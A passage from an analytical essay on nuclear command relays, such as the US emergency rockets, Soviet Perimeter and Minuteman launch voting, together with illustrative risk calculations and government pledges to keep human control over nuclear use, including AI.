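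According to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025), an officer in a launch control center recorded the broadcast by reading a long string of letters in the NATO phonetic alphabet while the deputy checked every word. If the officer made a mistake, they recorded the message again. The transmitter switched on about 31 seconds after the rocket's third stage stopped firing and played the recording repeatedly.

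The museum says the broadcast could last up to 30 minutes. In test flights over the Pacific, ground stations could read it for 14 to 22 minutes. A recording could be up to 90 seconds long, so 14 minutes was enough to play it nine times in full. If a crew had a 50 percent chance of copying the message correctly each time, nine independent attempts would give it a 99.8 percent chance of getting at least one correct copy. Repetition would not help a crew whose receiver had been destroyed or was out of range.

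National or military leaders had to choose an order and decide to use the rockets, and then a crew on the ground or in a command aircraft had to launch them, because the system had no automatic trigger. The rockets sent the order to bombers in flight and to missile forces on the ground, whose crews still had to check it and act. In April 1967, the crew of an airborne command post launched one of the rockets from California in a test.

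The War Zone suggests that if the missile crews were dead, "one would imagine" that backup equipment in the missile fields received the code and launched the missiles automatically. This is a guess, and it is unlikely because the message was a recording of an officer reading letters aloud. Such a recording is meant for a human listener, and launch equipment would have needed some way to turn the speech into commands. Cortino and Murphy say that the rockets broadcast launch codes to "operating centers", which also suggests human recipients.

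| | Perimeter's command rockets | Emergency Rocket Communications System |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Since 1985 | 1963–1991 |
| Who can start the relay | The reserve crew, once three conditions hold | Leaders and senior commanders |
| Role of explosion sensors | One of the crew's conditions | None |
| Message | Order that launch equipment can carry out | Recorded human voice |
| Recipients | Command posts and launchers; submarines through ground stations | Bomber and missile crews in line of sight |
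| Last human step | For some missiles, sending the order | Carrying out the order at the weapon |

The American system also needed a surviving leader or authorized commander to give the order, so it could not solve the problem of decapitation by itself. The pre-delegation described earlier addressed that problem.

According to the museum, secure communications satellites made the rockets unnecessary. The rockets' retirement also followed President George H. W. Bush's 1991 decision to end the standing nuclear alert, but Russia has kept its own rockets. A satellite can carry new messages at any time, while a rocket can broadcast for only half an hour. From the start of a war, however, a satellite in orbit is more exposed than a rocket waiting in a hardened silo.

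### Minuteman launch voting

American land-based missiles also require votes at the final launch stage, but from people rather than the sensors discussed earlier. A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two. After authenticating an order, the crews enable the missiles, which a code controller quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers in a center then turn their keys and switches together to send one launch vote. The missiles need votes from two different crews to launch.

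At Delta One, a former Minuteman center that is now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Each center directly controlled ten missiles. However, a key turn can send a vote to any number of missiles in the squadron (Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*). In principle, two crews, or four officers, could therefore launch all 50 of the squadron's missiles if they had the necessary codes.

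A center can also try to block a launch, but Wiese explains that several centers together can override it if the order is authorized. A single crew therefore cannot launch alone or permanently prevent the others from launching.

A launch requires votes from at least two of the five crews. If each crew had an independent one-in-thirty chance of voting for a mistaken launch, at least one would do so about 16 percent of the time, but two or more would do so only about 1 percent of the time. The voting rule therefore makes any launch less likely than it would be if each crew could launch on its own.

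The crews' votes are independent only if the error starts with a crew, for example when two officers decide to launch without an order. If a mistaken order comes from higher command, all five crews receive the same message, check it against the same codes and reach the same conclusion. The order is then a common-cause failure, and the fifth crew adds almost no protection beyond the first two.

Voting can also make retaliation fail. Suppose each center has an independent 30 percent chance of surviving an attack. Two or more would survive only 47 percent of the time, exactly one 36 percent of the time, and none 17 percent of the time.

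If only one center survives, its crew can cast one vote and needs a second from outside. The Park Service and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* both say that an airborne command center can supply the second vote. Neither describes a way for a lone center to launch, and Wiese quotes the code controller as saying, "One crew can't launch by themselves." By these accounts, if no aircraft is available, the surviving missiles stay in their silos even if the crew has a valid order.

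If no center survives, or if officers have reason to distrust all the crews, the Air Force can put the missiles in a mode that accepts launch commands by radio from an aircraft. This is relay to missiles, since nobody at the missile site takes part; the aircraft's crew takes the last human step instead.

Part of this arrangement has led to claims that the United States has a Dead Hand. Every six hours, crews must answer a prompt from the missile system. If they do not respond within ten minutes, the equipment starts checking for a command from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that a missed response cannot cause a launch, because the missiles still need a valid order from outside. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, adds that any other center can answer the prompt and that continued silence leads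 to further inquiries. Silence from a Minuteman crew changes who can deliver a launch order, while silence from the Soviet leadership, when Perimeter is armed, changes who can decide to give one.

These safeguards took time to develop. In *Doomsday Delayed*, Rubel (2008) recalls how he and other selected civilian officials at the Pentagon first learned about the launch arrangements designed into Minuteman. He thought the arrangements invited an accidental or unauthorized mass launch.

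### False and outdated orders

A relay passes on a mistaken order as efficiently as a correct one. Authentication, in which the recipient checks codes sent with the message, guards against forged orders but cannot show that the person who gave a genuine order was right.

In a timeline of an American launch on warning by Global Zero (2020), an organization that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the president chooses a response about 17 minutes after the attack begins. The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity and sends an order half the length of a tweet. The order specifies the launch time and the prepared option to carry out, and it includes unlock and authentication codes. It goes directly to submarines, missile crews and bombers as well as to the chain of command, and the crews take about two minutes to authenticate it. The order contains no information about what the president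 saw on the warning screens, so every code would still match if the screens were wrong.

A genuine order can also be out of date. Leaders might record it before a ceasefire, or before learning that an explosion was an accident. The danger is greater when a relay is slow to reach part of the force. With Yarynich's delay of 35 to 40 minutes, the most distant launchers could receive an order after the situation had changed.

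How far an error spreads depends largely on where it enters the system. FAS reports that in the 1990s a few Russian silos or regiments reported to the center that they were in "combat mode", but the main system could still prevent an accidental launch. It also reports that the central command system periodically dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. Russian officials denied that control was weakening. If the reports are accurate, the center could contain a local error, but its own breakdown would have stopped every order that depended on it. A false order from the center would be worse, because it would go to the whole force and no higher level could correct it.

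Designers could limit the spread of a mistaken order by requiring each region to confirm it separately, for example by checking for explosions in its own area. This would restore some of the independent judgment that a direct relay removes. But regions that the attacker had not yet hit would not launch, even though their missiles might be the most likely to have survived.

### Recall and prepared targets

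An intercontinental ballistic missile cannot turn back as a bomber can, so relaying the order directly to missiles leaves almost no time to correct an error once the order arrives. Relaying it to crews leaves a little more. The Park Service says the crew at Delta One would have finished its work in less than five minutes. According to FAS, Russian submarine crews have shown that they can fire from the pier 9 to 15 minutes after receiving an order. An order that specifies a later launch time would allow more time to correct an error, but the missiles would be exposed to attack until then.

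Leaders also need a way to cancel the order. They use command rockets when the ordinary lines have failed, so they may have no other way to reach the same crews. The American rockets carried a message recorded before takeoff, so a rocket in flight would have kept broadcasting its order after the leaders changed their minds. They could have launched a second rocket with a cancellation, but some crews would probably have received only one of the two messages, and others would have received both and had to decide which was current.

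A recall would probably stop only some of the launches. Launchers that receive the order first may fire before the cancellation arrives, while more distant ones hold back. The enemy would then have suffered a nuclear attack, and the launching state would have to persuade it that the attack was a mistake.

An order short enough to broadcast repeatedly can only select a plan that already exists. American emergency messages let leaders choose between major and limited attack options. The American rockets preserved that choice because a crew could record the order shortly before launch. As far as is known, Perimeter's reserve crew cannot choose the size of the response, so the relay would transmit the same order after a single explosion as after a full-scale attack.

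The target data in the missiles can make some errors less harmful. By default, the United States keeps its Minuteman missiles aimed at the open ocean, so one that launched by accident in peacetime would not hit a city. In a crisis, people have to retarget the missiles before firing them. Ocean targeting protects against an equipment fault but not a mistaken order, since crews who believed the order would retarget the missiles to carry it out. Soviet mobile launchers load the flight mission automatically, without this human step.

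### Forces that do not receive the order

A launcher contributes to retaliation only if it both survives and receives the order. If only a fraction r of the survivors receive the order in time, the number of targets they can destroy falls from sN, the surviving share of the full force's N targets, to about

r × s × N.

If only 60 percent of the surviving Soviet mobile launchers received the order, they could destroy 48 targets instead of the 80 that planners expected. Such relay failures are one reason Yarynich's likely retaliation could also be small. In that case, improving the relay might add more to the response than building more missiles.

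The average does not show which parts of the force are missing. If an attack destroyed the ground stations that relay orders to submarines, all the submarines might miss the order, even though they were the weapons most likely to have survived. They could come close to the surface to listen for other signals, but that would make them easier to find. The launchers that do receive the order cannot easily make up for the others, because each missile has its own assigned targets and a launcher may have no way of knowing which of the others have fired.

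## The combined designs compared

A state can combine the parts described so far in many ways, but five designs cover the main choices:

- Full human control: only the leaders can order retaliation, and nobody takes over their authority if they die.
- Armed in a crisis, with a crew: the leaders switch on a reserve system when they fear an attack, and a protected crew may launch if nuclear weapons explode and the leaders fall silent. This is Perimeter as Yarynich described it.
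- Armed in a crisis, without a crew: the leaders still switch the system on, but equipment then sends the launch order by itself. Surikov's rejected trigger and Belyakov's proposal come closest to this.
- Always armed, with a crew: the leaders give their preliminary authorization once and never withdraw it.
- Fully automatic: the system is always armed and has no crew.

All five designs have the same sensors and radio links, and all let leaders who are alive and in contact order a launch in the ordinary way. The last four also have a reserve route to launch, which opens only if the system is armed, the sensors indicate nuclear explosions and the leaders are silent.

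### Five events

The table shows how each design responds to five events. Italics mark the last human judgment that could have changed the result.

| Event | Full human control | Armed in a crisis, with a crew | Armed in a crisis, without a crew | Always armed, with a crew | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False missile warning | Launch only if leaders order it. *Leaders, on the warning* | Launch only if leaders order it. *Leaders, on the warning* | Launch only if leaders order it. *Leaders, on the warning* | Launch only if leaders order it. *Leaders, on the warning* | Launch only if leaders order it. *Leaders, on the warning* |
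| One accidental or third-party explosion in the capital | No launch. *Nobody is left to decide* | If armed, the crew may launch by mistake. *Crew* | If armed, mistaken launch. *Leaders, when arming* | The crew may launch by mistake. *Crew* | Mistaken launch. *Government that installed the system* |
| Conventional or cyber attack cuts communications | No launch unless leaders can still send an order. *Leaders* | No launch unless the sensors also err. *Crew, if they do* | No launch unless the sensors also err. *Leaders, when arming* | No launch unless the sensors also err. *Crew, if they do* | No launch unless the sensors also err. *Government that installed the system* |
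| Decapitation strike after a crisis | No retaliation unless leaders launched on warning. *Leaders, before the strike* | Retaliation if leaders armed in time and the crew agrees. *Crew* | Retaliation if leaders armed in time. *Leaders, when arming* | Retaliation if the crew agrees. *Crew* | Retaliation. *Government that installed the system* |
| Decapitation strike without warning | No retaliation. *Nobody has time to decide* | No retaliation, because nobody armed the system. *Leaders, in leaving it off* | No retaliation, because nobody armed the system. *Leaders, in leaving it off* | Retaliation if the crew agrees. *Crew* | Retaliation. *Government that installed the system* |

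A false missile warning does not open the reserve route in any of the designs, because nothing has exploded. It may, however, prompt leaders to arm a system that was off.

In an armed system, once an attack cuts communications, only the detonation rule keeps the reserve route closed. Such an attack is also likely. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that almost every major American military operation since 1991 began with air and missile strikes on radars, military communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, strikes on leaders could amount to decapitation even if the attacker did not intend it. Even an attack that only slowed the command system could look like the start of a disarming strike. Press expects frightened governments to respond by dispersing their forces, delegating launch authority or activating emergency communications. A government with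 a system like Perimeter would presumably arm it.

Only the always-armed designs help against a strike without warning. The Soviet Union could accept a system that was normally off because, as Podvig explains, it expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, with time to raise readiness. A government that fears a surprise attack would find it harder to leave the system off.

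The most worrying result is that an armed system responds to one accidental explosion in the capital as it does to a decapitation strike, because the reserve route receives the same signals in both cases. A design that reliably responds to a strike will therefore also tend to respond to an accident.

### Two chains of probabilities

For a system that leaders arm in a crisis, the risk of mistaken launch by the reserve route is a product of four probabilities:

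P(mistaken launch) = P(armed) × P(false finding of attack | armed) × P(silence | armed, false finding) × P(crew launches | armed, false finding, silence).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that leaders arm the system in half of all serious crises. In one armed crisis out of 1,000, the sensors report a nuclear explosion that has not happened. The leaders are out of contact at that moment one time in 100, and a wary crew launches one time in ten. All these numbers are invented. They give

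0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000005,

or one mistaken launch in two million crises.

Retaliation after a decapitation strike has a similar formula, with one more step because the order must also reach the forces:

P(retaliation) = P(armed in time) × P(attack confirmed | …) × P(silence recognized | …) × P(crew launches | …) × P(order received | …).

The dots stand for all the earlier steps. Suppose the leaders arm the system in time in 80 percent of real attacks, which is more often than in other crises because a real attack sets off real alarms. With invented figures for the other steps,

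0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49.

Retaliation fails about half the time, even though no single step looks weak. For five equally reliable steps to succeed together 90 percent of the time, each would have to work about 98 percent of the time. Every safeguard therefore makes retaliation less certain. Adding a sixth condition that held in 95 percent of real attacks would lower the chance of successful retaliation from 49 to 47 percent.

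Removing the crew would raise the chance of retaliation from 50 to 62 percent, but it would also make a mistaken launch ten times as likely. On these numbers, keeping the crew looks well worth the lower chance of retaliation.

That conclusion depends on whether the numbers describe a sequence. Engineers usually measure parts separately: a sensor on a test range, a telephone line in an ordinary month, a crew in an exercise. If the five figures for retaliation were separate measurements, the true chance could be anywhere from 35 to 80 percent. It would be near the bottom of that range if the failures tended to occur in different attacks, and near the top if they tended to occur in the same ones. If the four figures for mistaken launch were also separate measurements, the risk could be anything up to one in 1,000, which is 2,000 times the product of those figures.

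### One explosion that meets every condition

Suppose a single nuclear weapon explodes in the capital while the system is armed, whether it is a terrorist's bomb, a missile from a third country or one of the state's own weapons. Sensors of several kinds correctly report an explosion, so neither voting nor a second type of sensor prevents a mistaken launch. The same explosion kills the leaders or cuts their lines to the reserve post. A design without a crew then has no remaining barrier to a launch. In a design with one, the crew is the only barrier, and it sees what it would see in the first minutes of a decapitation strike.

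Podvig thinks an accidental detonation would probably not have led to escalation in most cases. The known Soviet accidents support him because they happened far from the leaders. Two nuclear-armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. In September 1977, a missile caught fire and exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine at Vilyuchinsk, in Kamchatka, and its warhead landed in the water undamaged. If that warhead had detonated, Moscow would still have been in contact with the reserve post, and the post's crew would have had no authority to launch. An explosion would be dangerous if it happened where the leaders are. A foreign or terrorist weapon seems more likely than an accident to cause one there, since a state has little reason to keep missiles in its capital.

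To recompute the risk, suppose such an explosion happens in one crisis out of 10,000, which makes it ten times rarer than the false sensor report in the first calculation. It silences the leaders 90 percent of the time. The crew launches 80 percent of the time, as it would in a real attack, because the evidence looks the same. The risk becomes

0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.000036,

or about one in 28,000 crises. A rarer first event has produced a risk 72 times as high, because it makes the later steps likely as well.

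The next table applies the same figures to all five designs over a year with one serious crisis. It assumes that the rest of the year adds another one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion in the capital, which matters only if the system is always armed. It also assumes that, under full human control, leaders do not launch before the warheads land.

| Design | Mistaken launch after an explosion in the capital, per year | Retaliation after a crisis | Retaliation without warning |
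|---|---|---|---|
| Full human control | None | 0% | 0% |
| Armed in a crisis, with a crew | 1 in 28,000 | 49% | 0% |
| Armed in a crisis, without a crew | 1 in 22,000 | 62% | 0% |
| Always armed, with a crew | 1 in 6,900 | 62% | 62% |
| Fully automatic | 1 in 5,600 | 77% | 77% |

Removing the crew from a system armed only in a crisis raises the risk of a mistaken launch by a quarter, while keeping the system permanently armed makes the risk four times as high. The first increase is small because the crew is assumed to be unable to distinguish a lone explosion from an attack, so it is not a good argument for removing the crew. If the crew launched after only 20 percent of lone explosions but still after 80 percent of real attacks, the risk with a crew would fall to about one in 110,000. Removing the crew would then make a mistaken launch five times as likely, slightly worse than the fourfold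 increase from arming the system permanently.

Waiting is one way for a crew to tell the difference, since half an hour of quiet after the first explosion would suggest an accident or an isolated bomb. A machine could apply the same test, but only if its designers had thought of it. Like requiring several explosions, waiting gives a real attacker time to destroy the post.

Conventional war connects the conditions in another way. Suppose one crisis in ten becomes a war in which strikes on the command system lead the government to arm the reserve system 90 percent of the time. The leaders are out of contact half the time, and the crew, which knows that a war is under way, launches 80 percent of the time. With the original one-in-1,000 chance of a false sensor report, the risk is

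0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.000036.

This risk happens to equal the risk from an explosion in the capital, so the two combined are twice as large as either alone. No weapon needs to explode in this case, but one sensor error has to occur during a war, when crews and sensors are under strain.

### The asteroid criterion

The only known source for the Soviet goal of making an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact is Podvig's interview with Gennady Khromov in October 2002. Podvig places the goal in the period when designers were working on the general command system, after the Soviet Union had chosen to ride out an attack. They also studied questions such as how many people should take part in the decision to launch. No published test shows that the finished system met this design goal.

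Podvig does not say how large an asteroid the designers had in mind. Astronomers commonly estimate that one about a kilometer across, large enough to do damage worldwide, strikes roughly once in 500,000 years, a yearly chance of two in a million. With one crisis a year, the first calculation put the risk of mistaken launch at one in two million, which would pass this test easily, but the risk from an explosion in the capital is 18 times too high.

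The goal covered only launches that nobody with authority had ordered. Preventing these is largely a matter of locks, so engineers can make some progress by testing the equipment that blocks an order and counting how many people would have to conspire to get around it. A crew is a weakness by this standard because its members might act without authority. A fully automatic system has no crew to disobey, so it could meet the asteroid criterion more easily than Perimeter, even though it would be far more likely to launch by mistake.

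Nobody can verify a comparable figure for mistaken launch, whereas astronomers can count craters and track asteroids with telescopes. Perimeter has served for nearly 42 years without a mistaken launch. Even if the risk had been the same every year, that record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 7 percent. Demonstrating a yearly risk of one in 500,000 in the same way would take about 1.5 million years without a mistaken launch.

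Calculation can't replace the missing experience, because the largest factors are political, such as how often a crisis occurs, whether a third party might bomb the capital during one, and what a few isolated officers would believe afterward. An analysis can also leave out a cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts overlooked something that produces a mistaken launch once in 1,000 years. That possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in 100,000, five times the asteroid figure, however carefully they calculated everything else.

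### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern artificial intelligence, and the governments were probably not thinking of Perimeter when they made them. The promises still raise the question of what counts as human control when a leader only arms the system, or when a crew has orders to launch if certain conditions are met and only confirms that they have been.

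France and the United Kingdom have made the broadest promise. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records their commitment to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out their sovereign decisions. The United States made its version of this promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in 2025. Hays quotes his statement that people remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

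The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached on November 16, 2024, is narrower. China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the understanding does not mention the warning data behind the decision or the launch that follows it.

In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI models, a senior American defense official said that policy still required "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI (*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

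In American law, Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 is only a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act has a stronger rule. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would bar autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not bar AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do.

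The draft was still not law in mid-November 2026, when Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). By October 15, the full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

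The table shows whether each text, read plainly, would allow the two doubtful cases, assuming the text applies to the technology in use.

| Text | A leader only arms the system | A crew must launch when the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| French and British policy | No, because nobody takes part in the launch | Allowed for the launch; doubtful for the automatic checks before it |
| American policy, 2022 and 2025 | No, for the same reason | Doubtful, because no president may have decided anything |
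| China and the United States, 2024 | Depends on whether arming is the decision | Allowed in form |
| Section 1638 | No, because arming comes before execution | Allowed, because turning a key is a human action |
| Pentagon statement, 2026 | Depends on whether arming is the decision | Allowed in form |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No, because equipment initiates the launch | Allowed in form |

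A government with no reserve crew could argue that arming the system is the decision to use nuclear weapons. On this view, the leaders have decided to retaliate under certain conditions, and the equipment only checks whether those conditions are met. But this contradicts the case for arming early, which was that arming commits leaders to very little, so they can do it on a doubtful alarm. If arming is the decision to launch, leaders need as much evidence to arm the system as they would to launch. If it is only a precaution, the equipment makes the later decision to launch.

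The second description fits the Pentagon's terminology better. Its directive on autonomous weapons defines them as systems that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Schwartz and Horowitz define automated nuclear use in the same way. By this definition, a system is still autonomous if a human only switches it on. The Pentagon's definition may change, because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026.

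A crew that only confirms the conditions passes most of the tests because the tests require little. Section 1638 requires a human action, and an officer who turns a key performs one even if he has orders never to refuse. The Pentagon statement requires a human in the loop but does not specify what that human must know or be free to do. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organization, told the newspaper that the presence of a person is not enough, and that the question is how far AI will influence the person's decision. A confirming crew raises the same problem even if its equipment contains no AI.

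The American policy is harder to apply after a decapitation strike because it refers to a president's decisions, and there may be none to execute if the president and every successor are dead or out of contact. The policy is also the only one of these promises that mentions ending nuclear use, and leaders cannot stop a system that launches after they have died. The Senate draft would create a similar difficulty because its general rules for autonomous weapons require ways for people to intervene or shut the system down. A crew could meet that requirement up to the moment of launch.

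An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June goes further than the Senate draft by covering systems that would enable the "autonomous or semiautonomous" use of nuclear weapons. Blair and others have called Perimeter semi-automatic, so the amendment, read broadly, could cover even a design whose crew is free to refuse.

Full human control satisfies all these texts. A fully automatic system seems to violate them all, but those that refer only to AI might not apply to a system that used the simple circuits of the 1980s. The Senate draft avoids this gap by naming autonomy as well as AI. None of the texts limits how long a system may stay armed, so they treat the two crewed designs alike, although permanent arming makes a mistaken launch four times as likely in the example above.

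Russia, the state known to operate Perimeter, has not joined any of these promises. In the UN's disarmament committee, it also voted against the draft of a resolution that the General Assembly adopted in December 2025. The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The committee approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted no, despite having made similar promises, so a vote against the draft is poor evidence of a plan to automate. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

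On October 19, 2026, India told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the understanding between Biden and Xi, this statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves open whether arming them counts as such a decision.

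The UN resolution asks governments to report voluntarily on how they keep people in control. A government could truthfully report that an officer must turn a key before anything launches. Other states would still need to know what that officer can see and whether his orders allow him to refuse, but governments have military reasons to keep both secret.
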